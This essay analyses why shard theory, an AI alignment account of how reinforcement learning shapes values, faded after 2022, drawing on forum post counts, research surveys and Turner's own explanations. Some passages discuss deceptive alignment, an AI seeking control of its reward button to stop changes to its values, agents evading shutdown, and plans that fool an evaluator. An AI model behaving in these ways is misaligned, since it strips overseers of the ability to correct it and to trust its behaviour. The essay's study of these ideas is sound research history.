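# Why the shard theory research program lost momentum after 2023

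## What shard theory claimed and who developed it

Shard theory is an account of how people, and AI systems that learn by trial and error, acquire values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed it in 2022, mostly in essays on the web forum LessWrong. They claimed that such minds develop many separate influences on their decisions rather than one fixed goal. They called these influences shards and held that each is active only in some situations.

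The theory belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Many researchers in the field worried about a powerful system pursuing a single objective that its designers had got slightly wrong. Pope and Turner thought this worry rested on a mistaken idea of what training does. A later commentary on the forum, *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, treats their work as both a theory of how human values form and a way of thinking about alignment. It recommends judging the claims one at a time, which makes sense here too. By 2024 little new work was appearing under the theory's name, but why people stopped working on it is a separate question from whether it was right.

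### How reward changes a network

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a numerical reward strengthens or weakens whatever produced a behaviour. The part that learns is the policy, a network that maps what the agent observes to a probability for each action it could take. The reward is just a number, which a program or a human rater attaches to what the agent did. Pope and Turner had in mind chiefly the policy-gradient family of methods, whose basic update is:

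change in parameters = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The parameters are the network's adjustable numbers. The gradient is the direction in which to move them so that the action just taken becomes more probable, and the learning rate scales the step. Working versions such as REINFORCE and PPO add refinements to this basic update. For instance, they often compare the reward with an expected level. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the makers of ChatGPT used a variant of PPO.

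Suppose an agent can take action A or action B. The network gives each action a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. The agent takes A and gets a reward of 1, with a learning rate of 1. Because the agent chose A, the gradient for A's logit is 1 minus A's probability, or +0.5, and the gradient for B's logit is the negative of B's probability, or −0.5. The logits therefore move to +0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises to e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), or about 0.73. A second rewarded choice of A would raise it to about 0.82. If the first reward had been 0, the probabilities would not have changed, and if it had been −1, the probability of A would have fallen to about 0.27.

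If the agent can also observe a scene, each action's logit can be a sum of weights, one per feature of the scene, with each weight multiplied by how active its feature is. Suppose a cleaning robot has two features, "trash in view" and "dog in view", and two actions, "pick up" and "move on", with every weight starting at 0. The robot sees trash and no dog, picks up, and receives the reward. Each weight then changes by the update above multiplied by its feature's activity. The trash feature has activity 1, so its weight for "pick up" rises by 0.5 and its weight for "move on" falls by 0.5. The dog feature has activity 0, so its weights don't change. The robot now picks up with probability 0.73 when it sees trash, but still with probability 0.50 when it sees only a dog.

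This arithmetic is behind the claim that learned influences depend on context, but it is exact only for a network this simple. A deep network learns its own features and uses many of them in many situations, so a reward in one setting can change behaviour in another. How separate the learned influences stay is an empirical question.

In the example, the reward multiplies the update during training. The robot does not observe the reward, and the calculation does not require the network to represent it. But the tutorial *off policy rl* derives the same formula as the direction that raises the average reward a policy earns, so training also pushes the policy towards high reward. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, relays an analogy from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Shah compared "training optimises the network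 for reward" to Newtonian mechanics and the update-by-update view to quantum mechanics, which is more faithful and harder to reason with. The disagreement was about what kind of network training produces, not about the mathematics.

### From updates to shards

A shard is a computation, formed by past reinforcement, that influences decisions only in certain situations. Most of the founders' examples are about people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary on the website of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where Turner then worked, uses the example of friendship. A friend smiles, the brain's reward circuitry fires, and credit assignment (the process that identifies what led to the reward) strengthens the thoughts responsible, such as the decision to tell a joke. After enough repetitions, the person has a friendship shard, which inclines them to spend time with the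 friend when the friend is nearby.

*Shard Theory: An Overview* (David Udell, 2022) traces the process from birth. A baby moves mostly at random until a lollipop reaches its tongue. The sugar triggers the baby's reward circuitry, which strengthens whatever computations were running just before, including one that responds to a bright red disk in the middle of the visual field. Later the baby learns that crying brings the red disk closer, and the two computations link up. Udell supposed that credit assignment is crude, something like "strengthen whatever started in the last 30 seconds". Such a rule also strengthens responses to many things that tend to accompany sugar, so the child comes to value many things.

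Applying the idea to people as well as networks requires some assumptions about the brain, which Pope set out in a June 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP (2023). He assumed that the genome specifies the brain's broad structure, some reflexes and a set of simple reward circuits, but very little of what a person later knows or values. On this view, people gain most of their knowledge by constantly predicting their next sensory input, and reward then steers that knowledge. Pope thought language models were trained in nearly the same way, since developers first train them to predict text and then apply a comparatively small amount of RL.

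When several shards are active at once, they "bid" for plans, a metaphor meaning that each active shard raises the probability of the kinds of plans that led to reward before. In Pope and Turner's example, a child with a juice shard sees a juice pouch, and the shard favours plans that the child predicts will end in juice, while other shards make the same plans more or less likely. The theory explains well why people play tricks on themselves, such as putting the Oreos out of sight to stay fit. Pope pointed out on AXRP that an agent with fixed values for biscuits and fitness would simply weigh the two and have no reason to hide information from itself. Hiding the packet makes sense if the biscuit shard is active only when an Oreo is visible. Udell described a student who turns down the best law school on offer because it would feed an egotism the student dislikes, so the student's other shards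 act before the egotism becomes too strong for them to stop.

Udell and Pope disagreed about what bargaining among shards would produce. Udell thought of shards as what a utility function (a single ranking of all outcomes) looks like when it has to fit in a limited brain, and he expected perfect bargaining among them to resemble the pursuit of one blended utility function. Pope told Filan that he had once thought something similar but no longer did. The shards would have to foresee every future situation and weigh each other's interests in all of them, which he judged would take far more computation than was feasible.

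Finally, shard theory claims that shards steer the agent towards things in its world model, its internal picture of how things are and what would follow from each action. While the robot clears a room, its active computations concern trash, bins and the route between them, so reward strengthens those computations. Turner's starkest example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. No plausible sum of future reward explains the act, but a value of protecting friends does, and past reinforcement could have built that value.

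Some facts do not fit shard theory easily. Pope discussed an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, which the rats hated, and then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer, although every reward they had received from it was negative. Pope's explanation was that the genome wires up a predictor of salty tastes, which learns during life where to find salt, and that a simple inborn rule makes those places attractive when the body is short of it. That may well be right, but it means that past reinforcement does not fully explain behavior, even in rats. Filan also raised twin studies, which find that separated twins resemble each other in many preferences. Pope's default guess was that any given trait is about half genetic, with the genome acting mainly through the reward circuits rather than writing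 in values directly. Udell found it puzzling that people get better with age at seeing which of their past actions were mistakes, since a crude, inborn credit-assignment rule should not improve.

### The reward claim

The most widely read of the essays was about reward alone. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, ran together several claims that are easier to test apart:

- Reward is not by definition the agent's goal. The word describes a job in training, and what the trained system pursues is a further fact.
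- Reward functions do not express goals. A utility function ranks outcomes by how good they are, while a reward function hands out updates. A dog trainer who wants the dog to stand on its hind legs first gives treats for lifting the front paws, without caring about lifted paws at all.
- Trained systems will not mainly seek reward. This is a prediction, and it could fail even if the other two claims hold.

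Turner's test for the prediction was whether an agent reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He called an agent that does so a "reward optimizer" and argued that training would not normally produce one. In his example, a person eats pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see everyone. None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had instead been thinking "this will set off my reward circuitry", the brain would have strengthened that thought, and Turner agreed that this could lead to wireheading, the direct pursuit of the reward signal. What training strengthens therefore depends on which computations are active when the reward arrives. A robot rewarded for putting away trash may learn that a button delivers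 its reward, but it has never been rewarded for pressing the button, and pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer puts trash away.

Training selects for agents that score well, but Turner argued that this doesn't mean it produces agents that pursue the score. Evolution selected for the spread of genes and produced people who mostly pursue other things. Similarly, if an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. This shows that selection alone doesn't prove reward-seeking, but it doesn't rule reward-seeking out. Turner's reason for ruling it out was that an agent that starts from nothing learns about trash long before it learns about reward. Language models, however, have already learned about reward from text before RL begins. Turner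 noted in the essay that he had not yet tried to analyse that case, which later experiments took up.

Certain RL algorithms have also been proven to arrive at the policy with the highest reward, but Turner responded that the conditions of these theorems fail in the real world. One such algorithm, value iteration, passes the value of a distant reward back step by step to the agent's current state, so the agent would eventually travel to the far side of the world for a very rewarding drug. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real training does not explore that way.

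He narrowed the essay's claims twice. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward always reinforces the computations that came before it, saying that this is not true in general. He wrote instead that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. In September 2023 he added that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent does not plan with an explicit model of its environment. He had accepted from the start that some people care about reward for its own sake, and he expected capable RL agents to have weaker, secondary values of that kind.

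### What followed for alignment

At the time, researchers commonly divided alignment into two steps. Outer alignment means writing down an objective that would be safe for a powerful system to pursue, and inner alignment means getting the system to pursue exactly that objective. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner argued that both steps are harder than the original problem and that neither is necessary. An agent that aims at high evaluations has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, and he was 95 per cent confident that such plans would exist for any such objective. He preferred, for example, an agent that cares about diamonds to one that cares about how a grader rates its diamond production.

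His evidence that another way exists was human beings. Pope and Turner had opened the series by complaining that many alignment proposals had intuitive appeal but little evidence behind them, according to the summary of their first essay on the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022). People are the one known case of general intelligence with human values, and by the argument above they did not get those values by adopting the objective of their reward circuitry, nor would anyone want them to adopt it. Turner cited a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain. She found the current pleasurable and spent whole days pressing the button that delivered it, neglecting her family, her hygiene and an open sore on the finger she used. In the field's terms, human values are inner alignment failures, and the founders concluded that developers should learn to produce a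 good failure of the same type. Pope compared this to copying a painting. A photograph captures only what the camera can measure, but a second painter who works as the first did may also reproduce the brushwork and the smell of the paint, even if nobody thought to specify them.

Shard theory's practical advice was to treat reward as a chisel, using it early in training to shape values that concern people. The reward itself did not have to describe the values the AI should end up with. If an AI has one fixed goal, a small error in that goal can be fatal, because a capable system pushes the world to whatever extreme the goal favours. An AI with many shards, some of which concern human welfare, would act on those too. Udell called these shards humanity's representatives on the inside and argued that even a small share of the future would be worth a great deal. Turner was more guarded, because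 a weak value can be eliminated entirely, as when a person decides that a fear of spiders is silly and goes to therapy to get rid of it. He thought that total failure would become easier to avoid but total success would become harder to reach.

The human case is an imperfect guide to AI. People form their values among others of similar strength who push back against bad conduct, and a reader of the founders' main essay objected that nothing comparable would restrain a much more powerful AI. The reply was that reinforcement itself shapes values and that developers control the reinforcement, but whether they can control it well enough is most of the alignment problem.

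The theory also bears on deceptive alignment, in which an AI understands that training would alter its goal, and behaves well until training ends so that it can keep the goal and pursue it later. The goal has to persist from training into deployment, which is natural if agents have one fixed goal and less so if they have many values that depend on the situation. But shard theory does not rule out deceptive alignment. Udell's law student acts to protect present values from future reinforcement, and a footnote to the reward essay records Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the reward button, to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse.

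### The people and the essays

LessWrong is a public forum for long essays on reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for alignment research, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma.

The core text is *Shard Theory* (2022), a sequence of twelve posts by Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith. Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, where his official work applied language-processing methods to biological data. Turner had written his doctorate on the theory of RL and, by his account, had believed until recently that RL agents pursue reward. Turner wrote eight of the posts alone and co-wrote three more, while Pope wrote one alone and co-wrote two. Foster and Smith have no byline on any individual post. Udell wrote his overview, which is not part of the sequence, in Team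 Shard. The team was at the time a group under the researcher John Wentworth in MATS, a mentorship program that trains new alignment researchers, and Turner later led it.

The main dates are these:

- From about February 2022, Pope and Turner worked out the theory together.
- In July 2022 they began the sequence, and the reward essay appeared in the same month.
- On 11 August 2022 Udell published his overview. He promised experiments and predictions registered in advance, and added that the theory would probably not pan out.
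- On 4 September 2022 came the central essay, *The shard theory of human values*, which went on to collect more than 260 karma on LessWrong.
- On 2 December 2022 Turner published the essay on inner and outer alignment, the last of the twelve.
- In early 2023 Turner and his MATS team studied a network that solves mazes, and then began to apply what they had learned to language models.
- On 15 June 2023 AXRP released its interview with Pope. Asked who called themselves shard theorists, he named "primarily myself and Alex Turner". He counted Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to building safe AI, as a close relation who did not use the name.

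## How far the work declined, and when

LessWrong's tag page for shard theory is the simplest record of how much people wrote about the theory. In March 2026 it listed 54 posts. One is a 2007 essay on evolution by Eliezer Yudkowsky, which got the tag long after he wrote it. Of the rest, 24 date from 2022, 20 from 2023, six from 2024 and three from 2025.

Posting dropped suddenly in mid-2023, which the yearly totals don't show. All 24 posts from 2022 appeared between July and December, after the founders began to publish, and 19 of the 20 from 2023 appeared by 15 June. That is four posts a month in the second half of 2022 and about three and a half a month from January to mid-June 2023. Between the AXRP interview with Pope in June 2023 and the following June, the page has only one entry, an announcement of the paper on the maze-solving network.

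The subject matter changed before the numbers did. Ten titles from 2022 contain the word "shard", against seven from 2023, three from 2024 and none from 2025. The three from 2024 are the only later posts that are plainly about the theory:

- *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, by a user named Rishika (71 karma)
- an argument by the user tailcalled that the shards are not in the network, and that studying a network's internals will therefore disappoint (22)
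- Alejandro Aristizabal's report of experiments on shard-like behaviour in RL agents (6)

The other six posts mostly have little to do with shard theory beyond the tag. The best known, with 170 karma, introduces gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns from chosen data to chosen parts of it. Turner's short essay on why an AI might seek power for its own sake (40 karma) comes closest to the founders' earlier writing. The rest are a link to a paper on learning from several types of reward, a dialogue by Steven Byrnes on whether certain rewards produce scheming AIs, an essay by Jonas Hallgren called *Have You Tried Thinking About It As Crystals?*, and an invitation to apply for mentorship with Turner and his colleague Alex Cloud.

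Karma did not fall along with the theoretical writing. In 2022 the highest scores went to the reward essay (385), the founders' central essay (261), their opening essay on humans as evidence about alignment (213), Udell's overview (167) and Lawrence Chan's *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (150). In 2023 two experimental posts scored higher than almost all of these: the maze study (334) and a post on steering the language model GPT-2-XL by adding a vector to its internal activations (441, the highest score on the page). Turner's April Fools' post "confirming" shard theory got 170, about twice as much as the best-received serious commentary that year, Leon Lang's *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (86). The median post scored 57 in 2022, 61 in 2023 and 31 in 2024, though the 2024 figure means little because it covers only six posts.

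### Did other theories decline too?

A fall in posts about one theory could reflect a fall in theoretical posts generally. Three other conceptual tags on LessWrong were active in 2022 and allow a rough check. *Natural Abstraction* covers the hypothesis that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same high-level concepts. *Infra-Bayesianism* covers a mathematical theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true state of the world. *Simulator Theory* covers the view that language models simulate the processes that produced their training text.

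| Tag | 2022 | 2023, to 15 June | Rest of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shard theory | 24 | 19 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Natural abstraction | 17 | 19 | 13 | 17 | 8 |
| Infra-Bayesianism | 12 | 14 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Simulator theory | 10 | 47 | 13 | 10 | 23 |

All four tags slowed in the second half of 2023. Infra-Bayesianism and simulator theory each lost a little over 70 per cent of their posts between the two parts of that year. Had shard theory declined at the same rate, it would have had about five posts in the later part instead of one. The date dividing the two parts comes from the shard theory page, which makes shard theory's drop look sharper than a date chosen in advance would. From 2023 to 2024, simulator theory fell further than shard theory, from 60 posts to 10. The other tags therefore shared much of shard theory's decline in posts.

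Shard theory differs from the natural abstraction and infra-Bayesianism programs in that its founders stopped working on the theory. John Wentworth, who originated the natural abstraction work, was still publishing on its mathematics at the end of 2023 and its concepts in March 2024. Vanessa Kosoy, a founder of infra-Bayesianism, posted a new technical result in May 2024. Pope and Turner published no comparable new statement of shard theory after 2022. Their departure from theoretical work is therefore the main thing to explain, more than the number of posts by other people.

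These counts are crude. Users apply tags by hand, often to their own posts, as LessWrong's log for the natural abstraction tag shows, and untagged posts are not counted. Ten of the 23 simulator theory posts from 2025 have a karma of 1 or less, and several of those concern physics or consciousness. One author can also change a total. Brittany Gelb wrote nine of the 16 infra-Bayesianism posts from 2025, and some of them only contain proofs for the others. A single user, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, posted six of the 13 natural abstraction posts from late 2023, all of them links to papers. Turner alone wrote eight of the 24 posts from 2022 on the shard theory page, so output could fall by a third if he changed his plans.

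The number of tagged posts also doesn't measure influence. A researcher can use an idea for years without writing about it under its old name, and readers who learned from the reward essay had no reason to use the tag.

### How the surveys listed it

Annual surveys of AI safety research are a second record that includes work published outside the forum. The earliest staff figure probably comes from an overview of the field, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. It has an entry for about four to six people who, since spring 2022, had been looking for patterns in the values that RL setups and humans produce. The description and the date both fit shard theory.

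The survey for 2023, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, listed shard theory as a live agenda in its theory section, with the founders, Pope and Turner, as the named researchers and the equivalent of four full-time staff. But the entry listed no new theory. It described the year's output as "really solid empirical stuff" in controlling and interpreting networks, and referred readers to a separate entry on activation engineering, the family of methods that includes steering. Turner was also named in that entry, and Pope was named under a different agenda, on tracking how language models' behaviour drifts when they help to train themselves.

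A year later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) changed the heading to "(Descendents of) shard theory" and commented, "Now more of an empirical ML agenda". It named six researchers, including Pope and Turner, and estimated between one and ten full-time staff. The three outputs it listed for the year were gradient routing, Turner's essay on power-seeking and Rishika's essay on humans. Only Rishika's essay was directly about the theory, and it also appeared in the list of critiques. Of the eight critics on that list, six had posted under the tag between September 2022 and March 2023, and the other two were Rishika and tailcalled. Most of the published criticism therefore dates from the months when the theory was growing or had just stopped growing.

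Funding had not stopped either. The 2024 survey counted more than $581,458 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, some of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy through MATS, compared with $123,000 for infra-Bayesianism. The people who had done the theoretical work could still raise money for research.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts gradient routing under capability removal, alongside other ways of making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its entry on shaping the characters of language models lists shard theory as a related topic. It lists Turner under Google DeepMind, under a method that prompts for mild misbehaviour during training so that the misbehaviour does not spread, and under research on how stories about AI affect the systems trained on them. The compilers spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two in 2025, so the surveys'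 staff numbers are guesses, but the change in labels does not depend on those numbers.

### Three different endings

"Lost momentum" can refer to three events, and they happened at different times.

The founders stopped publishing new theory in December 2022. In his last theoretical post of the year, on 17 December, Turner argued that positive values are more robust than prohibitions. His only solo post on the page in 2023 is an April Fools' joke, and Pope's only solo post there dates from August 2022. The AXRP interview in June 2023 was a long explanation of the theory, but most of its ideas were already in print.

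People other than Pope and Turner carried on for a little longer and wrote all six tagged posts from January 2023. These were mostly attempts to state the theory more precisely. Besides Lang's list of claims, they included Beren Millidge's translation of the theory into machine-learning terms, Charlie Steiner's complaint that the alignment plan had overlooked free parameters, and Lang's proposal for an experiment on agents that learn to evade shutdown. After 25 January, nobody outside the founders' circle put the word "shard" in the title of a tagged essay until June 2024. More loosely related discussion, such as whether capable agents must have one coherent goal, continued until about the start of May 2023.

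The name "shard theory" took longest to disappear. Turner's team still used it in March 2023, when they collected predictions for "shard theory mechanistic interpretability results" ahead of the maze study. They left it out of the titles of the maze post ten days later and the GPT-2-XL post in May. The last tagged post with "shard" in its title is Aristizabal's experiment of September 2024, and the survey that December already referred to the theory's descendants.

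### Six possible explanations

Six explanations are worth testing against these dates. More than one could be true, and an explanation that fits the founders may not fit everyone else.

- *The theory was too imprecise to test.* If so, attempts to define a shard or derive a prediction should come before the decline and should fail, and the experiments should turn out compatible with both the theory and its rivals. The posts of January 2023 are the right kind of evidence at about the right time. They show people asking for precision, but not yet that its absence made anyone leave.

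- *The founders changed jobs.* Output should then drop within a few months of a move, and the new work should follow the new employer's interests. A job that began after December 2022 cannot explain why the theoretical posts stopped that month, unless the founder was already preparing for it. It could still explain why they never resumed.

- *The founders turned to arguing for optimism about AI in general.* In that case they should have gone on writing essays at something like the old rate, with a different conclusion. Shard theory would survive as a premise in a larger argument, or drop out because the argument no longer needed it. The new essays should begin around the time the old ones end, and a gap of many months would count against this explanation.

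- *People grew tired of the debate.* This could apply to writers or to readers. Tired writers should complain about the forum, answer fewer comments and publish elsewhere, while perhaps believing the theory as firmly as before. Tired readers should vote and comment less, and there is little sign of that before the posts stopped. Median karma held up in 2023. Comments on the median post fell by half, from 21 to about 10, but mainly because the founders' own essays, which had drawn the longest arguments, were no longer appearing. Posts by other people drew roughly ten comments in both years.

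- *The field moved to language models.* Shard theory grew out of thinking about RL agents that start from nothing, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks before Turner's last theoretical post of that year. On this explanation the founders' new work should be about language models, and theories with no special connection to them should decline as well. The other tags give mixed support. Simulator theory, which is about language models, grew about sixfold in 2023 but then shrank to its old size, while natural abstraction had as many posts in 2024 as in 2022. A change of subject alone doesn't account for that pattern. Researchers may also have been moving from essays to experiments.

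- *The theory gave the people who believed it nothing distinctive to do.* Someone can accept that AI systems have many context-dependent values and still find that the next useful step is to build better training or steering methods, which researchers who reject the theory would build too. Believers should then carry on with productive work under other names, mention shard theory as an inspiration and never retract it. The "descendants" heading fits this. It also fits a theory that failed quietly, so the test is whether the founders went on endorsing the theory after they had stopped working on it.

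## The founders' accounts of why they stopped

Turner has explained several times why he stopped working on shard theory. He was tired of arguing about it on LessWrong and wanted to run experiments, and he still thought the theory was broadly right. He gave most of these explanations a year or two after he stopped, and the earliest evidence of his reasons is a joke.

### Statements from 2023

In an April Fools' post of 2023, Turner announced that he had downloaded the language model GPT-NeoX-20B and discovered that it had exactly 46 shards. (Developers split large models into several files for download and call these files shards.) He drew the mock lessons that he had wasted months arguing on LessWrong when he could have run an easy experiment, and that people should stop arguing about speculative approaches in huge comment threads and find ways to test their beliefs. The shards he described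 include one that makes the model recommend just one more LessWrong post before any real-world action, and a "Hindsight Bias Shard" that makes it believe it knew the answer all along.

The joke is weak evidence of Turner's motives, but he made it less than four months after his last theoretical essay, and the same complaints appear later in earnest.

In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*, posted on 5 December 2023, the LessWrong user Bird Concept (2023) asked for open feedback on the site. Turner replied that he mostly felt bad about it. He slightly dreaded logging on and didn't expect to find much insight there. He also complained of groupthink, though he thought it had improved over the previous year or two.

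One participant, who had raised concerns about AIs built on shard theory, asked why Turner kept arguing with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long a source of the view of AI risk that he rejected, when other objections remained unanswered. Turner replied that he no longer saw much value in more theoretical research, "even in shard theory", which he rated well above other kinds of theory. He thought his time was better spent reading papers and doing experiments at Google DeepMind. He had been worn out by arguing about theory on the site since "last December", which must mean December 2022, the month of his last theoretical essay. The participant answered that concentrating on experiments only makes sense if the general direction is right, and that shard theorists had not dealt with basic objections to theirs. This seems a fair complaint, since Turner's reasons for not replying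 had little to do with whether the objections were any good.

He gave a fuller explanation to Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, in a LessWrong comment thread. A footnote to the comment mentions the site's review of posts from 2022, which opened on 5 December 2023, so it probably dates from that month or later. Ngo had complained that shard theory was not really a theory, and that its advocates ignored the most interesting question, which was how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner said that he had written about that question once and had more to say about the theory. But he had "got stuck and burned out" before getting past the introductory material, for these reasons:

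- People told him that everyone already knew this, or that they had invented it long ago, when they didn't seem to him to understand it.
- He was failing to get many of his intuitions across.
- Further theory seemed less important, especially as he had not yet confirmed by experiment that real systems develop several shards that depend on the situation.

He was sick of the site, he wrote, and decided to just get results.

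Turner thought people mistook the theory for something simpler, which would reconcile the first two reasons, since an idea that everyone knows should be easy to convey. Ngo, for example, commented that shard theory mostly restated machine learning researchers' default assumption that a network is just a set of heuristics. Turner had always taken that assumption to mean a collection of shallow statistical functions, whereas he meant heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence, so that the order in which they form matters. Ngo asked whether he was one of the people who had made Turner feel this way, and Turner said no.

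Some evidence supports the claim that Turner had more to write. In an earlier exchange about the same gap in the theory, he mentioned models he had not yet published and said he was writing pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan. In the footnote to the Ngo comment, he also concedes that the review had shown him that more people appreciated the shard theory posts than he had realised. He seems to have judged the theory's reception by the people who argued with him.

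### The October 2024 retrospective

The most complete account is on the research page of Turner's own website, where he added reflections on his older projects in October 2024. The page dates the work on shard theory to February through December 2022. He switched to empirical work at the end of that year, he wrote, for three reasons:

1. AI was moving quickly, and he wanted to make a concrete impact.
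2. He had become emotionally tired of arguing with people on LessWrong.
3. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet is not very productive.

As Turner remembered it, Critch's advice was that someone who wants other people to accept their models of the world should first do something those people don't know how to do, show them the result, and mention shard theory when somebody asks how they did it. Turner says this was when he came up with steering vectors, the technique behind the GPT-2-XL post. The page dates the first of them to January 2023, so he went from theory to experiments within weeks and had not become exhausted with research in general.

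He also followed the second half of the advice. In a later post about the limits of steering, Turner recalled finding the first steering vector while trying to change the strength of a maze-solving agent's "cheese-seeking shard". But the credit did little for the theory, since researchers could use steering without adopting the theory that led to it.

The retrospective still called shard theory "broadly correct". Turner's main regret was that he and Pope never got far into its more interesting parts, because they underestimated how much work it would take to explain the initial intuitions. He thought readers still did not fully understand even the reward essay. He was not sure what he should have done differently, but supposed there must have been something.

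Turner probably had to explain the reward essay for two years both because readers were impatient and because the essay ran several claims together. He narrowed it twice, so some of his critics were arguing against claims he later gave up or restricted. He revised his view of reward again in 2025 and 2026.

Turner wished he had set out his claims as a list of propositions, because arguments in that form are easier to criticise and their mistakes are easier for the author to notice. He also wished he had called the work the "shard frame", since the word "theory" had confused some people. A frame can be useful without making specific predictions, whereas people expect a theory to be falsifiable. Ngo had made much the same objection. Turner presented these as faults in the exposition, not as reasons for stopping. He thought a formal shard theory was possible and hoped to supervise work on one,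 though he found it harder to say what the shards of a chatbot would be than those of a person or a maze-solving network.

On the same page, he was more critical of some of his other old work. He called the intended uses of his early research on limiting AI's side effects "quaint", and wrote that he sometimes fantasises about retracting his best-known paper on power-seeking in case it misleads people. His willingness to say that other projects had gone wrong makes his favourable verdict on shard theory a little more credible, but only a little. He objects to the power-seeking paper because it treats reward as the agent's goal, which is the mistake that shard theory set out to correct, so his criticism already assumes that shard theory was right.

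According to the dates on the page, Turner spent about four years on side effects and nearly three on power-seeking, with a long overlap, and ended both in June 2022. He spent eleven months on shard theory, then four studying networks' internal mechanisms. Changing subjects was fairly normal for him, but this change had larger consequences because so few other people were working on shard theory.

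### Leaving LessWrong

Turner launched the website around the end of October 2024, so he wrote the retrospective while preparing to leave the forum. In the launch announcement, he said that he didn't want to be on LessWrong anymore, and that the site and parts of its community did not meet his standards for discourse, truth-seeking, charity and community health. He left a fuller explanation for another time.

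None of these complaints is about whether shard theory is true, and the rest of the announcement suggests that he still stood by it. He moved all 120 of his LessWrong posts to the new site and used the central shard theory essay to illustrate the site's design. He also offered $50 to anyone who found an analogy in his posts since 7 July 2022 that had no mechanism to support it. That is the date of an essay on why the genome cannot directly specify human values, from the month when the founders began publishing the shard theory series, so the bounty covered the essays in that series. He probably would not have offered it if he had thought those essays were unsound.

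In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the announcement, Turner wrote that comments on the site had led him to ruminate anxiously or irritably, so he had mostly not commented that year. He planned to keep posting copies of his work there but, with a few exceptions, not to read the replies.

The new site has no comment section, so if arguing with commenters had been the only obstacle, Turner could now have written the advanced material that he had told Ngo about. He launched the site with his new essay on power-seeking but did not resume the exposition of shard theory. He later returned to the forum as well. In September 2026 his LessWrong profile said that he didn't use the site much anymore, yet he was posting and commenting there again. His recent comments included some long defences of his reasoning about reward, and others on AI security and Google's work for the US military, but they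 didn't take up the unfinished parts of shard theory. Weariness is a good explanation of why he stopped in December 2022, but his low opinion of further theoretical work seems more important in explaining why he never started again.

### The other founders

No comparable statement by Pope, Charles Foster, Logan Smith or David Udell is known. One could still exist, since Turner gave his most detailed explanation in a reply in someone else's comment thread.

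Pope's silence matters most because he was Turner's equal partner in the theory. In June 2023, six months after Turner's switch, AXRP still introduced Pope as a leading researcher in the shard theory community, and he discussed what research the theory implied. He may not have thought he had stopped. The three numbered reasons in Turner's retrospective are all about Turner. Only the remark about underestimating the work of explanation also covers Pope, but it is Turner's description of a shared problem and does not establish why Pope wrote no more essays on the theory.

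It would not be surprising if the others moved on without announcing it. Foster and Smith had signed none of the individual posts, and Udell had doubted the theory's prospects from the start.

### How far to trust Turner's account

The date of the switch is well established. Turner gave it in late 2023 and again in October 2024, and it matches the date of his last theoretical essay and the start of the maze work in January 2023. The evidence for his weariness is nearly as strong. The April Fools' post was already making fun of the months he had spent arguing, which suggests that his later falling-out with LessWrong did not distort his memory of 2022. The post's "Hindsight Bias Shard" looks like an early version of his complaint about people who said they had known it all along.

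The other reasons in the retrospective, the pace of AI and Critch's advice, are less certain. Neither appears in the reply to Ngo, and Turner might have added them later. The pace of AI is plausible because ChatGPT had just come out when he switched, but by October 2024 it was also an obvious reason to give. Critch may well have given the advice, but the version Turner remembered matches what Turner did next so closely that hindsight has probably shaped it.

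Turner told Ngo that theory had come to seem less important partly because he had not tested its basic predictions. This is not among the three reasons given in the 2024 retrospective. It deserves more weight than the retrospective gives it, because it concerns the state of the research and because the April 2023 joke toasting "only taking three months before running the first experiment" supports it.

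Turner's account could also be too generous to the theory, since it is more comfortable to believe that readers misunderstood an idea than that they understood it and were unconvinced. In a later exchange on LessWrong, another researcher told him that comment threads rarely change minds because they are a poor way to communicate about subjects that both sides have studied for years. About a year later, Turner rejected this explanation. He pointed out that in early 2022 Pope's arguments had overturned his whole view of alignment in two weeks, and that most of them had reached him through shared documents, which convey no more than comments do. He concluded that people in comment sections try hard not to look wrong and forget to look for the truth. But Pope was working with him in private, where admitting a mistake is easier. The example therefore shows that written arguments can persuade,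 but it is little evidence of whether the people who resisted Turner's arguments in public were being defensive or had good reasons.

Turner gave another example from early 2023, when a basic RL result came out opposite to what shard theory predicted. He went for a walk and considered that the theory might be entirely wrong, then realised that he had plotted the data incorrectly and the prediction had held. He told the story to show that he could doubt his own ideas quickly, and it does show that he thought an experiment could count against the theory. But people tend to look harder for errors in results they dislike, and the story doesn't show whether he would have rechecked a plot that agreed with him.

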